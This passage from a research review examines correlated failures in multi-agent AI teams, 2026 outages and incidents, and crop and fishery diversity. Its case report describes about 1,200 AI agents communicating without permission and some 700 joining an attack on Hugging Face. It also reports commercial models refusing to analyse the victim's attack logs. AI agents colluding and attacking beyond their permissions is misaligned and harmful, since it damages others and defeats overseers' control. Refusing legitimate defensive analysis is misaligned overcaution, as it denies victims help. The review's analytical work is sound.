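In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested teams that used a single model and teams that combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each team had two to four agents. The teams worked on 11 optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through 50 cities, and a program scored each solution. The researchers compared each way of working together with independent attempts by the same kind of team. The table gives the average change in score over eight of the problems, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1.

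| How the agents worked | Same model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Each revised the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One solved, one reviewed, one revised | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Two proposed solutions and debated them | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| All proposed separately, then one combined the proposals | +0.012 | +0.016 |

In the first three arrangements, contact between agents slightly helped teams that used a single model and hurt mixed teams. Mixed teams kept their small gain only when the agents made their proposals before seeing anyone else's. The difference between the two kinds of team is least certain for debate, where there is an 88% chance that it is real. Independent attempts by different models already covered more kinds of solution, so mixed teams also had more variety to lose. None of the arrangements beat the best single-agent method on average.

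Ann and colleagues attribute the loss to agents abandoning their own approaches once they read another agent's complete solution. Their measurements only partly support this. The average distance between solutions barely changed, from 0.315 for independent mixed teams to 0.312 after debate. It fell to 0.229 only when an agent combined the proposals, mostly by copying the best one. Independent attempts by a single model also averaged 0.312, so by this measure the mixed teams were hardly more diverse to begin with. The drop in performance may be real, but the study has not established its cause.

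The benefit of mixing is uncertain too. In a separate test on three problems, mixed teams that worked independently scored 0.188 higher than teams with one model. Without one problem, the gain falls to 0.014. On that problem, GPT-4o gave the same simple answer every time, and that answer happened to score best. The mixed teams gained because they included the model that suited the problem. Mixing therefore protects a user who doesn't know in advance which model that will be.

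Debate sometimes helped mixed teams a great deal. When the task was to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, mixed teams found a valid solution after debate in all ten runs, while single-model teams did so in two. When the task was to choose numbers from 1 to 100 so that no three were evenly spaced, mixed teams succeeded in none of ten runs and single-model teams in six. Excess weight is easy to spot and fix, but three evenly spaced numbers are harder to find in a long list. Ann and colleagues suggest that criticism helps when it identifies a specific fault that the other agent can repair.

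### Larger groups and expert roles

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three to seven agents that wrote research proposals together. For each setting, the researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics, and each session produced one proposal. They measured diversity with a score that estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains.

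Going from three agents to seven raised the average score per topic from 3.09 to 3.32, so the four extra agents added very little variety. The researchers divide this score by the number of agents and report a fall from 1.03 to 0.47 per agent. Dividing this way is misleading because it presents a modest rise as a large fall, even though a session produces one proposal however many agents take part.

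The agents' roles had a larger effect. Groups of agents posing as first-year doctoral students scored 8.1 across all topics, and groups posing as experts from different fields scored 4.6. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to authority, which they think makes agents agree too soon. Their results only partly fit this explanation, because groups with a senior leader scored 6.9, higher than the 5.6 for groups without assigned ranks.

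These comparisons are between different kinds of group and don't include the same agents working alone, so they cannot separate the effect of interaction between agents from the model's own tendencies. Most of the groups used only DeepSeek-V3. The researchers report that the group structures ranked in the same order when they mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The stable ranking shows that group structure still matters in mixed groups, but it doesn't show that mixing models makes the groups' proposals more diverse.

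### Two causes of lost diversity and their remedies

Agents can lose diversity because their model tends to produce the same answers, or because they read one another's messages. Fadel and colleagues argue that addressing the first kind of loss requires changing the model, while addressing the second requires changing how the agents communicate. Cutting the links between 25 copies of a model cannot restore the variance they lose even when working alone. Replacing some of the copies with another model might, but the benefit could disappear if the agents read one another's answers before giving their own.

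Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting every agent's judgement before the discussion starts, to limit the loss from contact between agents. In their groups, 62–69% of the total fall in variance had happened by the second round. They would count only the first answers as votes and treat later ones as arguments. The independent proposals in the study by Ann and colleagues follow the same principle.

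Having agents write separately protects diversity only if someone keeps the separate answers and uses them. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents wrote alone, then discussed their ideas and merged them into a single proposal, so the separate drafts were not kept. Writing alone first lowered the diversity of the final proposals from 3.13 to 2.67 in groups of agents posing as senior researchers, and made almost no difference in groups posing as students.

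Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity more to the structure of the groups than to the model. But they also found that GPT-5.1 kept producing similar proposals whatever roles and communication patterns they gave it. Better discussion rules would help little with a model like that, and running a model alone is the quickest way to find out whether it behaves this way.

### From small groups to large populations

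Most of these teams had between two and 25 agents. Real populations can be much larger. Passaro and colleagues note that about 1,200 agents took part in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Results from small teams do not scale up simply to larger populations, because a short cascade can reach every agent in a small team.

Suppose each agent in a one-way chain passes an error to the next 92% of the time. In a chain of four agents, the error reaches 89% of them on average. Xie and colleagues found the same share in the one framework where the error did not reach every agent. In a chain of 1,000, the error reaches an average of 12.5 agents, or about 1%. A supervisor's error, however, needs only one step to reach every worker, however many there are. The finding about hubs is therefore more likely to hold in large systems than the finding that errors usually reach the whole team.

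Populations can also behave differently as they grow. Passaro and colleagues simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents that had to agree on one of two words. They used stored probabilities from four language models instead of running a model for every agent. In one case, agents based on GPT-4o nearly always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of the time with 1,000 agents and every time with 100,000. Someone who tested only the unrestricted population would have predicted the wrong word for the one with fixed neighbours, and testing that network with only 1,000 agents would have understated how reliably "he" wins in larger populations.

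For most of the models, limiting which agents could meet also made it easier to overturn the population's preferred word. With Phi-4, this took a median of 29% of agents when any two could meet, but 13% when each had four neighbours. With Llama, limiting contacts made the preferred word harder to overturn. A safety test therefore needs the right model as well as a realistic network.

Who controls the agents also changes with scale. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems run by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The small teams in these experiments resemble the first kind, where one operator can change the instructions, cut links or stop every agent. In open environments, according to the paper, failures appear at the scale of the population,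 and many controls are beyond any single organisation's reach.

The experiments also leave out some protections that deployed agents may have. Fadel and colleagues told their agents that they could not look anything up. An agent with access to records or measurements might catch a false claim. Many of the models were small or well behind the best available in late 2026. Newer models may be better at checking claims, but if errors keep becoming more correlated as capability rises, they may also share more mistakes. In the largest simulations, every agent in each population followed the same model, so the results don't show how much mixing models would help.

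## Case reports: outages and AI incidents in 2026

In five incidents in 2026, an alternative helped only if it did not depend on whatever had failed. AI did not cause Microsoft's outage in November, but the outage is the best documented of the five incidents, and it took down an AI assistant along with email. The other four were overlapping outages of three chatbots, an attack by AI agents, a government order against one AI developer, and the defeat of a proposed security standard.

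### Microsoft 365, 12 November

Microsoft 365 provides email, video meetings, file storage and other office services to companies, governments and schools. At 16:20 UTC on 12 November, most users of Exchange Online, its email service, lost access to their mailboxes. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption ended at 16:10 the next day, though its severity varied by region and over time. Redmond (2026) reported in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* receiving email again after nearly 18 hours. Teams, the meeting and chat service, and the AI assistant Copilot also had problems.

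In its final Post Incident Report, published on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a dormant Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle traffic for Exchange Online. The defect made a server stop responding under heavy load. It was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used and was not present in standard Windows.

That load arose because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and believes it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

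Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes a preliminary version of the report at length. Together with 365Fanatic's summary, it gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves to the gateways that also serve Exchange Online, and isolated servers later fail in some regions |
| 16:20 | Engineers receive a high-priority alert about Exchange Online |
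| Within two hours | More than 80% of the gateway servers are unresponsive |
| 19:20 | Engineers have worked out that the high load comes from missing servers, not from extra traffic |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other attempted repairs have not worked |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The disruption ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The defect was a common cause because it gave all the affected servers the same weakness. The failure then spread as a cascade, as load and capacity models describe. When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent its users to working servers, which made those servers more likely to fail too.

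If a fraction f of the servers is missing and the rest share the traffic equally, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − f) times its normal load. Nearly 14% of capacity was missing before the outage, which adds about 16% to the load on each remaining server. The load doubles when half of the servers are missing and reaches five times normal when 80% are missing. Redistributing traffic is sensible when a few servers fail for unrelated reasons, but when servers fail because of load, turning some users away would protect the remaining ones better.

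Microsoft had taken several precautions that should have prevented the outage. It had load-tested the July update that introduced the defect, but on older, weaker machines. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Testing on both kinds of machine might have revealed it.

Microsoft had also released the update gradually over several weeks. A gradual release temporarily creates diversity, because servers with the old version can keep working if the new one fails. But this defect appeared only under certain kinds of load. When that load arrived, more than three months after the release, the new version was already in use worldwide.

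Microsoft had two gateway systems, which it described as "independent and heterogenous". When Teams had trouble on the morning of 12 November, its traffic switched from one system to the other, as it should with a diverse backup. Microsoft described the switch as typical behaviour. But the second system also served Exchange Online and contained the defect. The switch therefore put extra load on email, and two services that could have failed separately now depended on the same servers.

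Divisions between regions did not contain the failure either. Microsoft separates its servers into groups it calls capacity units, but another fault allowed the cascade to spread between them. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists the failed containment system as one of the causes. A network map would have shown that the regions were separate, but only a stress test could have shown whether the barrier between them worked.

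Recovery took so long partly because the backlog of waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure. Its usual rollback tools were also of little use because the change was months old. Engineers eventually wrote an update that restored the earlier behaviour of the Windows code. The company then brought services back in stages and checked that each stage was stable, according to a statement reproduced in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026).

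The defect may not be the whole explanation. In notices carried by IsDown (2026), Microsoft attributed an outage in January 2026, six months before the faulty update, to high load after maintenance had reduced the capacity of some North American infrastructure. The January outage may have involved different servers, so it doesn't contradict the November report. But it shows that maintenance and high load could cause an outage at Microsoft even without this defect.

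#### What still worked

Some companies switched to the telephone. Kerner (2026), in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, stresses that the outage also disrupted businesses that were not Microsoft's customers. A company with a different email supplier could still send messages, but a partner that relied on Microsoft might not receive them, so using a different supplier protects a company only in part. The telephone helped because most people already had one, though a company that made its calls through Teams would have had less protection.

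Email also tolerates delay. Microsoft found no business messages that were permanently lost; they waited in queues until the service recovered. Some messages to personal mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). But a queue does not help when a message is urgent. Tsai quotes reports that some doctors could not send patients updates about medication changes.

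Several security and administration tools failed along with the services they were meant to protect. A feature that removes malicious emails after delivery worked more slowly because it lacked current information about threats. When Microsoft could not check a link, some users who clicked on it could skip the check. Administrators lost access to parts of Intune, which they use to manage their organisations' devices. An attacker would have met weaker defences during the outage, although Microsoft said the outage was unrelated to a cyberattack or AI agents.

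The outage affected hospitals, police departments, schools and part of the Japanese government's computer systems. It fell well short of a civilisation-scale failure because service returned within a day and people could do the most urgent work in other ways.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September

On 3 September, three of the best-known AI services had problems at the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that single services often have outages but all three failing at once is unusual. The companies run competing models, so the overlap looked like a test of whether diversity among suppliers protects users.

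The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Some reports call SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, by its older name, xAI.

| Service | Start (UTC) | Length of the main disruption | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:23 | 2 hours 53 minutes | An infrastructure issue |
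| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | Up to about 3½ hours | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 34 minutes | A routing error |

Neither report confirmed a common cause. Microsoft, Amazon and the network company Cloudflare, whose services many websites use, had reported no major incident at the time. CircleID noted that this left either coincidence or a dependency that public status pages do not show.

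A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible, but it is inferred from a rental agreement and similar start times. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, that Anthropic was renting Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceXAI later apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage. But SpaceX has other data centres, and SpaceXAI's statement, as Xinhua reported it, did not identify the building or the partners. Anthropic did not name an outside supplier.

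The timing supports that inference better than it supports a cause common to all three. Claude and Grok began to fail seven minutes apart, while ChatGPT followed more than an hour later. Suppose that Claude and ChatGPT have incidents equally often, and that these are unrelated to Grok's. A Claude incident that starts within seven minutes of a Grok incident, before or after, has to fall in a 14-minute window. A ChatGPT incident that starts during a three-hour outage has a 180-minute window. The ChatGPT coincidence is therefore about 13 times as likely as the Claude one, however frequent the incidents are.

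If each service had one incident every five days, the chance of the close match between the Claude and Grok outages would be about 0.2%, and the chance that a ChatGPT incident began during their outage would be 2.5%. The five-day figure is invented, and the calculation tests a pattern that someone had already noticed. The result gives investigators a reason to examine the Claude and Grok outages together, but it does not show what caused either.

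OpenAI reported that a routing error prevented some users from reaching ChatGPT, which suggests that the outage was not caused by users of the other services switching to ChatGPT and overloading it. Such an overload would have been a cascade between companies with different models. OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors, for which Xinhua reported no cause.

The value of a second supplier that day depended on which one it was. Someone who relied only on Claude faced 173 minutes of disruption. Leaving aside OpenAI's second incident, Claude and ChatGPT both had problems for 34 minutes, while Claude and Grok could have both had problems for about 166. Counting vendors would not have shown this difference, because Claude and Grok are also different models from rival companies.

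Google's Gemini may have been another alternative. Some users reported problems with it, but Google had not acknowledged an outage, and its cloud service history listed no Gemini incident that day. The three companies that did acknowledge outages each repaired their own service. This is consistent with separate faults, though a common trigger can also require separate repairs.

CircleID notes that separate failures in the same period can cause customers much the same trouble as a shared one. That is true while the outage lasts, but the cause matters a great deal to someone choosing a backup afterwards. Two suppliers that use the same data centre will fail together whenever it fails, while two whose failures overlapped by coincidence will rarely fail together again.

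### The attack on Hugging Face, July

In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents communicated with one another without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets shared by developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research later reviewed the incident.

The agents came from a single developer and could influence one another through messages. Either fact could explain why so many took part in the attack. Agents with similar training might have acted alike even without contact, which would make the attack a common-cause failure. Or a few agents might have drawn in the rest, which would make it a cascade. These explanations cannot be distinguished by the number of participants, and a real incident has no comparison group like the one in Fadel and colleagues' experiment.

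About 500 of the agents did not join, so membership of the group did not determine what an agent would do. They may have refused, which would mean that even agents from one developer had some response diversity. Or they may never have received the relevant messages or had the opportunity to join, in which case a longer incident might have involved more of them.

The incident also shows a weakness in rules that keep agents apart. A developer who runs 1,200 agents on separate tasks can treat them as 1,200 separate risks only while the agents cannot communicate. But these agents all belonged to OpenAI, so one organisation had the authority to stop them. A similar group spread over many companies would have been harder to shut down.

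A second failure occurred during the investigation, when commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs. Investigators instead used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Attack logs contain much of the same material as instructions for an attack, so a model trained to avoid helping attackers may also refuse to help the victim. Models from different companies may refuse for the same reason, and adding another commercial model with similar rules would not have helped.

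The open-weight model was useful because it responded differently to the same material. Running it on the investigators' own computers would also have removed the need for a provider's approval. But differences between models also carry a risk, as in the earlier pathogen example, because an attacker, like the investigators, needs only one model that complies.

### Anthropic's withdrawn models, June

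On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July. For customers, the withdrawal resembled an outage much longer than Microsoft's, although nothing in the models or data centres had broken.

Customers lost the models because they all depended on a supplier that one government could order to stop, not because the failure spread from one customer to another. A company that ran its software in several regions, kept spare servers and tested its backups would still have lost the models in every region at once. Engineers could not restore access, because the order would stand until the government changed its position.

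The order did not cover Anthropic's less advanced models, and other companies offered models of their own. A business that used one of the withdrawn models to summarise documents could probably switch to a weaker one with little loss. Switching would have been harder for a business whose product relied on abilities that only the strongest models had. It would also have needed time to adapt its instructions and test the results, unless it had done so in advance.

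Switching to another American company would have reduced a customer's dependence on Anthropic but not on the US government. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of the government's licensing policy reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Two competitors with different models and data centres were therefore subject to decisions by the same authority. A customer that wanted protection from such decisions would have needed a supplier in another country, or a model it already held and could run itself.

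Those alternatives also have dependencies. A foreign supplier is subject to a foreign government, and anyone who runs a model still needs chips and electricity. Being able to withdraw a model can also prevent harm if the model is dangerous, since stopping one supplier is quicker than persuading thousands of users. This case shows how wide the effect of one decision can be, but it doesn't establish whether the decision was right.

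### HAWK and the backup standards, July

A *digital signature* lets a computer check who sent a message or a software update and whether anyone has altered it. Large quantum computers could break the signature methods in common use today, so NIST has been choosing replacements. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review.

On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its Claude Mythos Preview model had found the attack while working with one researcher, in 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Each extra bit of strength doubles the work of breaking a key, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would divide the work by about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July.

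The failure remained isolated because nobody had deployed HAWK, so no bank or software company had to replace keys or check old signatures. If HAWK had been a widely used standard, the same discovery would have affected every system that relied on it, and an attacker could have exploited the weakness before anyone announced it.

NIST had already published two quantum-resistant signature standards in 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on *hash functions*, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. HAWK also used lattices but depended on a different lattice problem, so an attack on it would not necessarily work against ML-DSA. A general advance in solving lattice problems could threaten both, and SLH-DSA would then be the better backup because it does not use lattices.

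NIST applied the same reasoning to encryption in March 2025, when it selected HQC, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. HQC is a backup in case someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM, the standard NIST still recommends first for this task. ML-KEM uses lattices, while HQC uses error-correcting codes, which were first developed to repair damaged messages. HQC could not have replaced HAWK, because it does not produce signatures.

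This is a more deliberate kind of diversity than buying from several vendors. If ten companies sold separately written versions of ML-KEM, the separate code would protect against programming mistakes, but a mathematical attack on the method would defeat all ten. HQC protects against such an attack because it uses different mathematics. However, it needs more computing resources than ML-KEM, and developers must maintain a second method that they may never use.

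An organisation that keeps HQC in reserve and switches to it after an attack on ML-KEM protects only its future messages. Anyone who recorded earlier traffic could still decrypt it. If the organisation instead combines keys from both methods from the start, an attacker has to break both to read a message. Combining them adds much protection only if a discovery that defeats one method is unlikely to help against the other.

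AI could make such discoveries coincide even when the mathematics differs. Until now, partly different groups of specialists have studied each method, and progress against one has been weak evidence of progress against the rest. A model that is good at finding attacks can work on all the methods in the same month. If each attempt cost as much as the HAWK attack, ten would cost about $1 million. The attempts might well fail against the other methods, and one success against HAWK is not enough to estimate how many are vulnerable. But estimates of the chance that a standard and its backup will both fail should now allow for an attacker who gets better at breaking both at once.

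### Failures that nobody reports

These five cases became public because the failure was visible or because someone chose to publish it. Near misses and small failures seldom get as much attention. On 12 November, isolated Microsoft servers failed in the hours before the main outage. If traffic had fallen instead of rising, the other servers might have absorbed the load, and few people outside the company would have heard about the failures. Outsiders cannot count how often failures have been contained this way, at Microsoft or elsewhere.

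This makes it impossible to calculate from such cases how often diversity works. Suppose organisations with diverse systems have 1,000 small faults in a year, and 1% grow into major outages. Organisations with uniform systems are fewer and have only 100 faults, but 5% grow. The news would cover ten major outages in diverse systems and five in uniform ones. A reader might conclude that diversity makes outages more likely, even though each fault in a diverse system was one-fifth as likely to grow.

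The way cases are selected can also make diversity look more effective than it is. Journalists write about the company that switched to the telephone, or the open-weight model that did what others refused to do, because those make good stories. They may not mention a backup that failed along with the main system, especially if its owner doesn't want to discuss it. The five cases here are even less like a random sample, because they were chosen to illustrate different kinds of dependence.

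The published explanations can also change. During the outage, Microsoft pointed to an earlier network capacity upgrade and a recent network change. Its preliminary report described the July defect and attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue. Its final report attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. These changes don't necessarily indicate bad faith, since investigators learn more as they work, but someone who studied only the first statement would have drawn the wrong lesson. For the September outages, the companies' brief explanations did not answer the most important question about shared infrastructure.

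A detailed case can still establish that a mechanism exists. The case of Microsoft's gateways shows that a switch between two different systems can carry trouble from one service to another. To learn how often this happens, researchers would need records of all such switches, including the many that worked and gave nobody a reason to write about them.

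## Field studies: diversity in crops and fish stocks

Records from farms and fisheries cover uneventful years as well as disasters. Researchers can use them to compare real losses in diverse and uniform populations, which nobody has done for AI systems at scale. The best-known cases are an epidemic in American maize, a trial of mixed rice in China and a salmon fishery in Alaska. The maize and rice cases involved diseases that spread from plant to plant, while the salmon case concerned how often many separate populations had a bad year at the same time.

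### The maize epidemic of 1970

Companies produce hybrid maize seed by crossing two inbred lines. Maize plants can fertilise themselves, so workers used to pull the pollen-bearing tassels off the line chosen to bear seed. From the early 1960s, companies avoided this expense by using Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stops a plant from making working pollen. Plants inherit cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, from their seed-bearing parent, so the hybrids also carried the Texas type. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85–90% of the maize grown in the United States in 1970 had it.

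The crop looked more varied than it was because the hybrids came from many inbred lines. In spring 1970, the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that this variety hid a shared weakness, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*. An earlier test with another disease had pointed to the cytoplasm. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025) describes how researchers there planted inbred lines that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm. The plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant.

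Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had done little damage in the United States until a new strain adapted to Texas cytoplasm. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, traces the strain to the Philippines in 1961 and to the US Corn Belt in 1969. Between February and June 1970, it spread through the south-eastern states. Wind carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario.

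Most estimates put the loss from the 1970 southern corn leaf blight at about 15% of the national crop. Bauer's figure comes from comparing the harvest with an earlier forecast of 4.8 billion bushels. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels short, partly because of drought. Bruns also gives 15%, worth $1 billion at the time, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives 16%. AgWeb's estimate is much higher, at 25%.

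If the whole 15% loss fell on plants with Texas cytoplasm, those plants lost about 17% of their yield on average. Some fields lost nearly everything, while dry weather in the western Corn Belt held the fungus back. Bauer thinks the epidemic required the combination of a susceptible crop, a strain that could attack it, and warm, damp weather. The uniform crop made a national epidemic possible, but the weather strongly affected how much of the crop was lost.

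Growers recovered by planting seed that lacked Texas cytoplasm, which meant pulling tassels by hand again. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* credits this seed with saving the next harvest, although the new hybrids did not perform as well. Bauer gives more credit to the weather. The fungus appeared earlier in 1971 than in 1970, and many farmers still planted susceptible seed. But the worst-hit areas planted more of the resistant seed, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August slowed the disease. Only about 5% of the acreage in the surveyed part of the Corn Belt had severe infection in late August, and yields set a record. The plant pathologist Pataky dates the full replacement of Texas-cytoplasm seed to 1972, after one cycle of seed production.

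*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the usual view that breeders blundered and presents the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology. Bauer's account supports this in part, since nobody knew about the weakness when companies adopted the cytoplasm. But even if each company's choice was reasonable, the country was exposed because so many companies made the same one. They were able to limit the damage afterwards because they still had lines without the cytoplasm and knew how to use them.

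### Mixed rice in Yunnan

The 1970 epidemic had no comparison group, because nobody grew the same crop with varied cytoplasm. Youyong Zhu and colleagues made a direct comparison in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (*Nature*, 2000). They worked with thousands of farmers in Yunnan, in south-west China, where rice blast, another fungal disease, was a serious problem. Glutinous rice sold for more than hybrid rice but was much more susceptible to blast, so farmers grew little of it.

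Berkelaar (2004) reports that farmers in the trial planted four rows of hybrid rice between each row of glutinous rice, and that the researchers compared these fields with single-variety fields. *Cultivar Mixtures* (Castro, 2001) gives the area as 812 hectares in the first year and 3,342 in the second.

Blast was 94% less severe on glutinous rice in the mixed fields, and Rice Today reports that the variety's yield rose by 89%. That increase must be relative to the amount planted, because a mixed field holds far fewer glutinous plants than a uniform one. The hybrid rice yielded as much per hectare as it did when grown alone, so the mixed fields produced more grain in total. By the end of the trial, farmers had stopped spraying fungicide.

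Resistant plants slow an epidemic in two main ways. They dilute the supply of susceptible plants, so a spore has to travel further to find one, and they catch spores that might otherwise have reached one. Castro gives a simple formula for the effect:

Disease in the mixture = mⁿ × disease in a uniform susceptible field

Here m is the share of plants that are susceptible and n is the number of cycles in which the fungus has infected plants and produced new spores. If one plant in five is susceptible, disease falls to a fifth of its former level after one cycle and to a twenty-fifth after two. So mixing lowers the reproduction number, as in the branching model. The formula leaves out the layout of the field and assumes that the other plants are immune, which the hybrid rice was not.

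Two other effects contributed in some trials. A spore that lands on a plant it cannot infect can trigger defences that protect the plant against other strains. Castro reports that this may account for 20–40% of the reduction in disease where several strains are active. The second effect comes from differences in plant height. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005), in *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures*, studied glutinous rice that stood 35–40 cm taller than the hybrid. Growing it among the shorter hybrid plants cut the number of mornings with saturated air from 20 to 2.2, and the share of its leaf area covered in dew from 84% to 36%. Blast needs moisture, so part of the benefit came from drier leaves, which have no obvious counterpart in AI.

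### Results from other fields and crops

Later trials confirm that mixing rice varieties reduces blast, though usually by less than it did in Yunnan. *Rice blast control drives yield benefits from variety mixture in rice* (Song, 2024) combined 1,255 observations from 38 publications. Mixing cut the odds of disease by 80% in glutinous rice and by 34% in hybrid rice. If half the plants in a uniform glutinous field had blast, an 80% cut in the odds would leave one plant in six diseased.

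Song also found that where there was no blast, hybrid rice yielded 8% less in a mixture than alone. Where every plant in the uniform field was diseased, it yielded 6% more in the mixture. A farmer who grows a mixture therefore gives up some hybrid rice in healthy years to lose less in bad ones, although the glutinous rice from the same field can make up for the shortfall.

Other crops gain less. *Cultivar mixtures increase crop yields and temporal yield stability globally. A meta-analysis* covers twelve crops and reports an average yield gain of 3.8%. Rice gained 16.1%, barley 0.9% and sorghum nothing. The Yunnan rice trial is therefore one of the most favourable cases. Berkelaar adds that some of the rice pairings Zhu's team tried did not control blast.

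Each added variety also tends to bring a smaller gain. In wheat trials that Castro reviews, mixtures of two varieties reduced stripe rust by an average of 31%, mixtures of three by 42% and mixtures of four by 49%. The only mixture of five reduced it by 48%. Mixing works best against a disease that specialises in particular varieties and whose spores travel far. A wheat mixture controlled leaf rust, which fits that description, better than tan spot, which spreads from crop residue and infects several species.

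### Salmon in Bristol Bay

Sockeye salmon return from the sea to spawn in the rivers of Bristol Bay, Alaska, where they form several hundred separate populations. The populations differ in how long they spend at sea and when in the season they return, so a year that is bad for one may be good for another. In *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010) estimated from five decades of data that annual returns would vary 2.2 times as much if all the fish belonged to a single uniform population.

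This 2.2-fold reduction is much smaller than independence would give. If 300 equally large populations varied independently, their total would vary about 17 times less than a single population (the square root of 300). In the earlier formula for averages, a 2.2-fold reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between populations.

Diversity reduced fishery closures more than it reduced variability in salmon returns. Managers close the fishery when too few salmon return, and Schindler and colleagues estimate that closures would be ten times as frequent with a uniform population. Scientific American reports this as one closure every two to three years instead of one every 25. Closures depend on extreme years, which become much more common as returns vary more. If returns followed a bell curve, 2.2 times the spread would increase closures from one in 25 years to about one in five, a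 smaller increase than in the researchers' own model.

Nobody has observed Bristol Bay with a uniform salmon population, so both figures are calculated. The Snake River basin provides a rough check. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found that more than 90% of Chinook populations there had become more synchronised over 40 years in which hatchery releases increased. Bristol Bay's populations showed no such trend. The rivers differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that hatcheries were responsible.

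Correlation can also rise while the number of populations stays the same. *Regional-Scale Declines in Productivity of Pink and Chum Salmon Stocks* compares the productivity of stocks in Washington and British Columbia before and after 1990. The average correlation between stocks rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for chum salmon and from 0.12 to 0.29 for pink salmon.

### The insurance hypothesis

Ecologists explain results like these with the *insurance hypothesis*, which Yachi and Loreau set out in 1999. It holds that biodiversity stabilises an ecosystem because species respond differently to changing conditions, so when some decline, others can compensate. The hypothesis therefore depends on these differences, known as response diversity. *Combining field experiments and predictive models*, a study of pastures, states the same condition.

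Tang, Li and Lu (2026), in *The illusion of functional stability*, looked for this insurance among microbes in a Chinese river basin. They took 52 samples from streams, reservoirs, sewers and treatment plants. In each sample they measured how far the microbes had the same genes for processing nutrients, and how far their gene activity rose and fell together. They then calculated

Insurance = average overlap in genes × (1 − average correlation in activity)

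In an invented example, a sewer community with an overlap of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 scores 0.10, while a stream community with a lower overlap of 0.35 and a correlation of 0.2 scores 0.28. In the real samples, the sewers and treatment plants also had the most species able to do one another's work but the least insurance, because those species reacted similarly to changes.

Tang and colleagues' evidence for missing insurance is indirect, because they did not disturb the water and observe a community collapse. But their score combining the number of possible substitutes with response diversity predicted carbon dioxide and methane levels, while neither measure did so alone. Actual losses did occur in the 1970 maize crop, whose inbred lines varied but shared the same cytoplasm.

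Tieman and Markou apply this reasoning to AI and argue that diversity protects a system only if it is relevant to the way the system might fail. They note that refusals were rare among the agents involved in July's attack on Hugging Face. If so, those agents had little relevant response diversity, however many of them there were.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hedden and Raghavan warn against drawing conclusions about algorithms too quickly from farming, and the comparison holds better for some features than others. Shared susceptibility is the closest match. Seed companies sold many hybrids with the same kind of cytoplasm, much as software companies sell many products built on the same base model.

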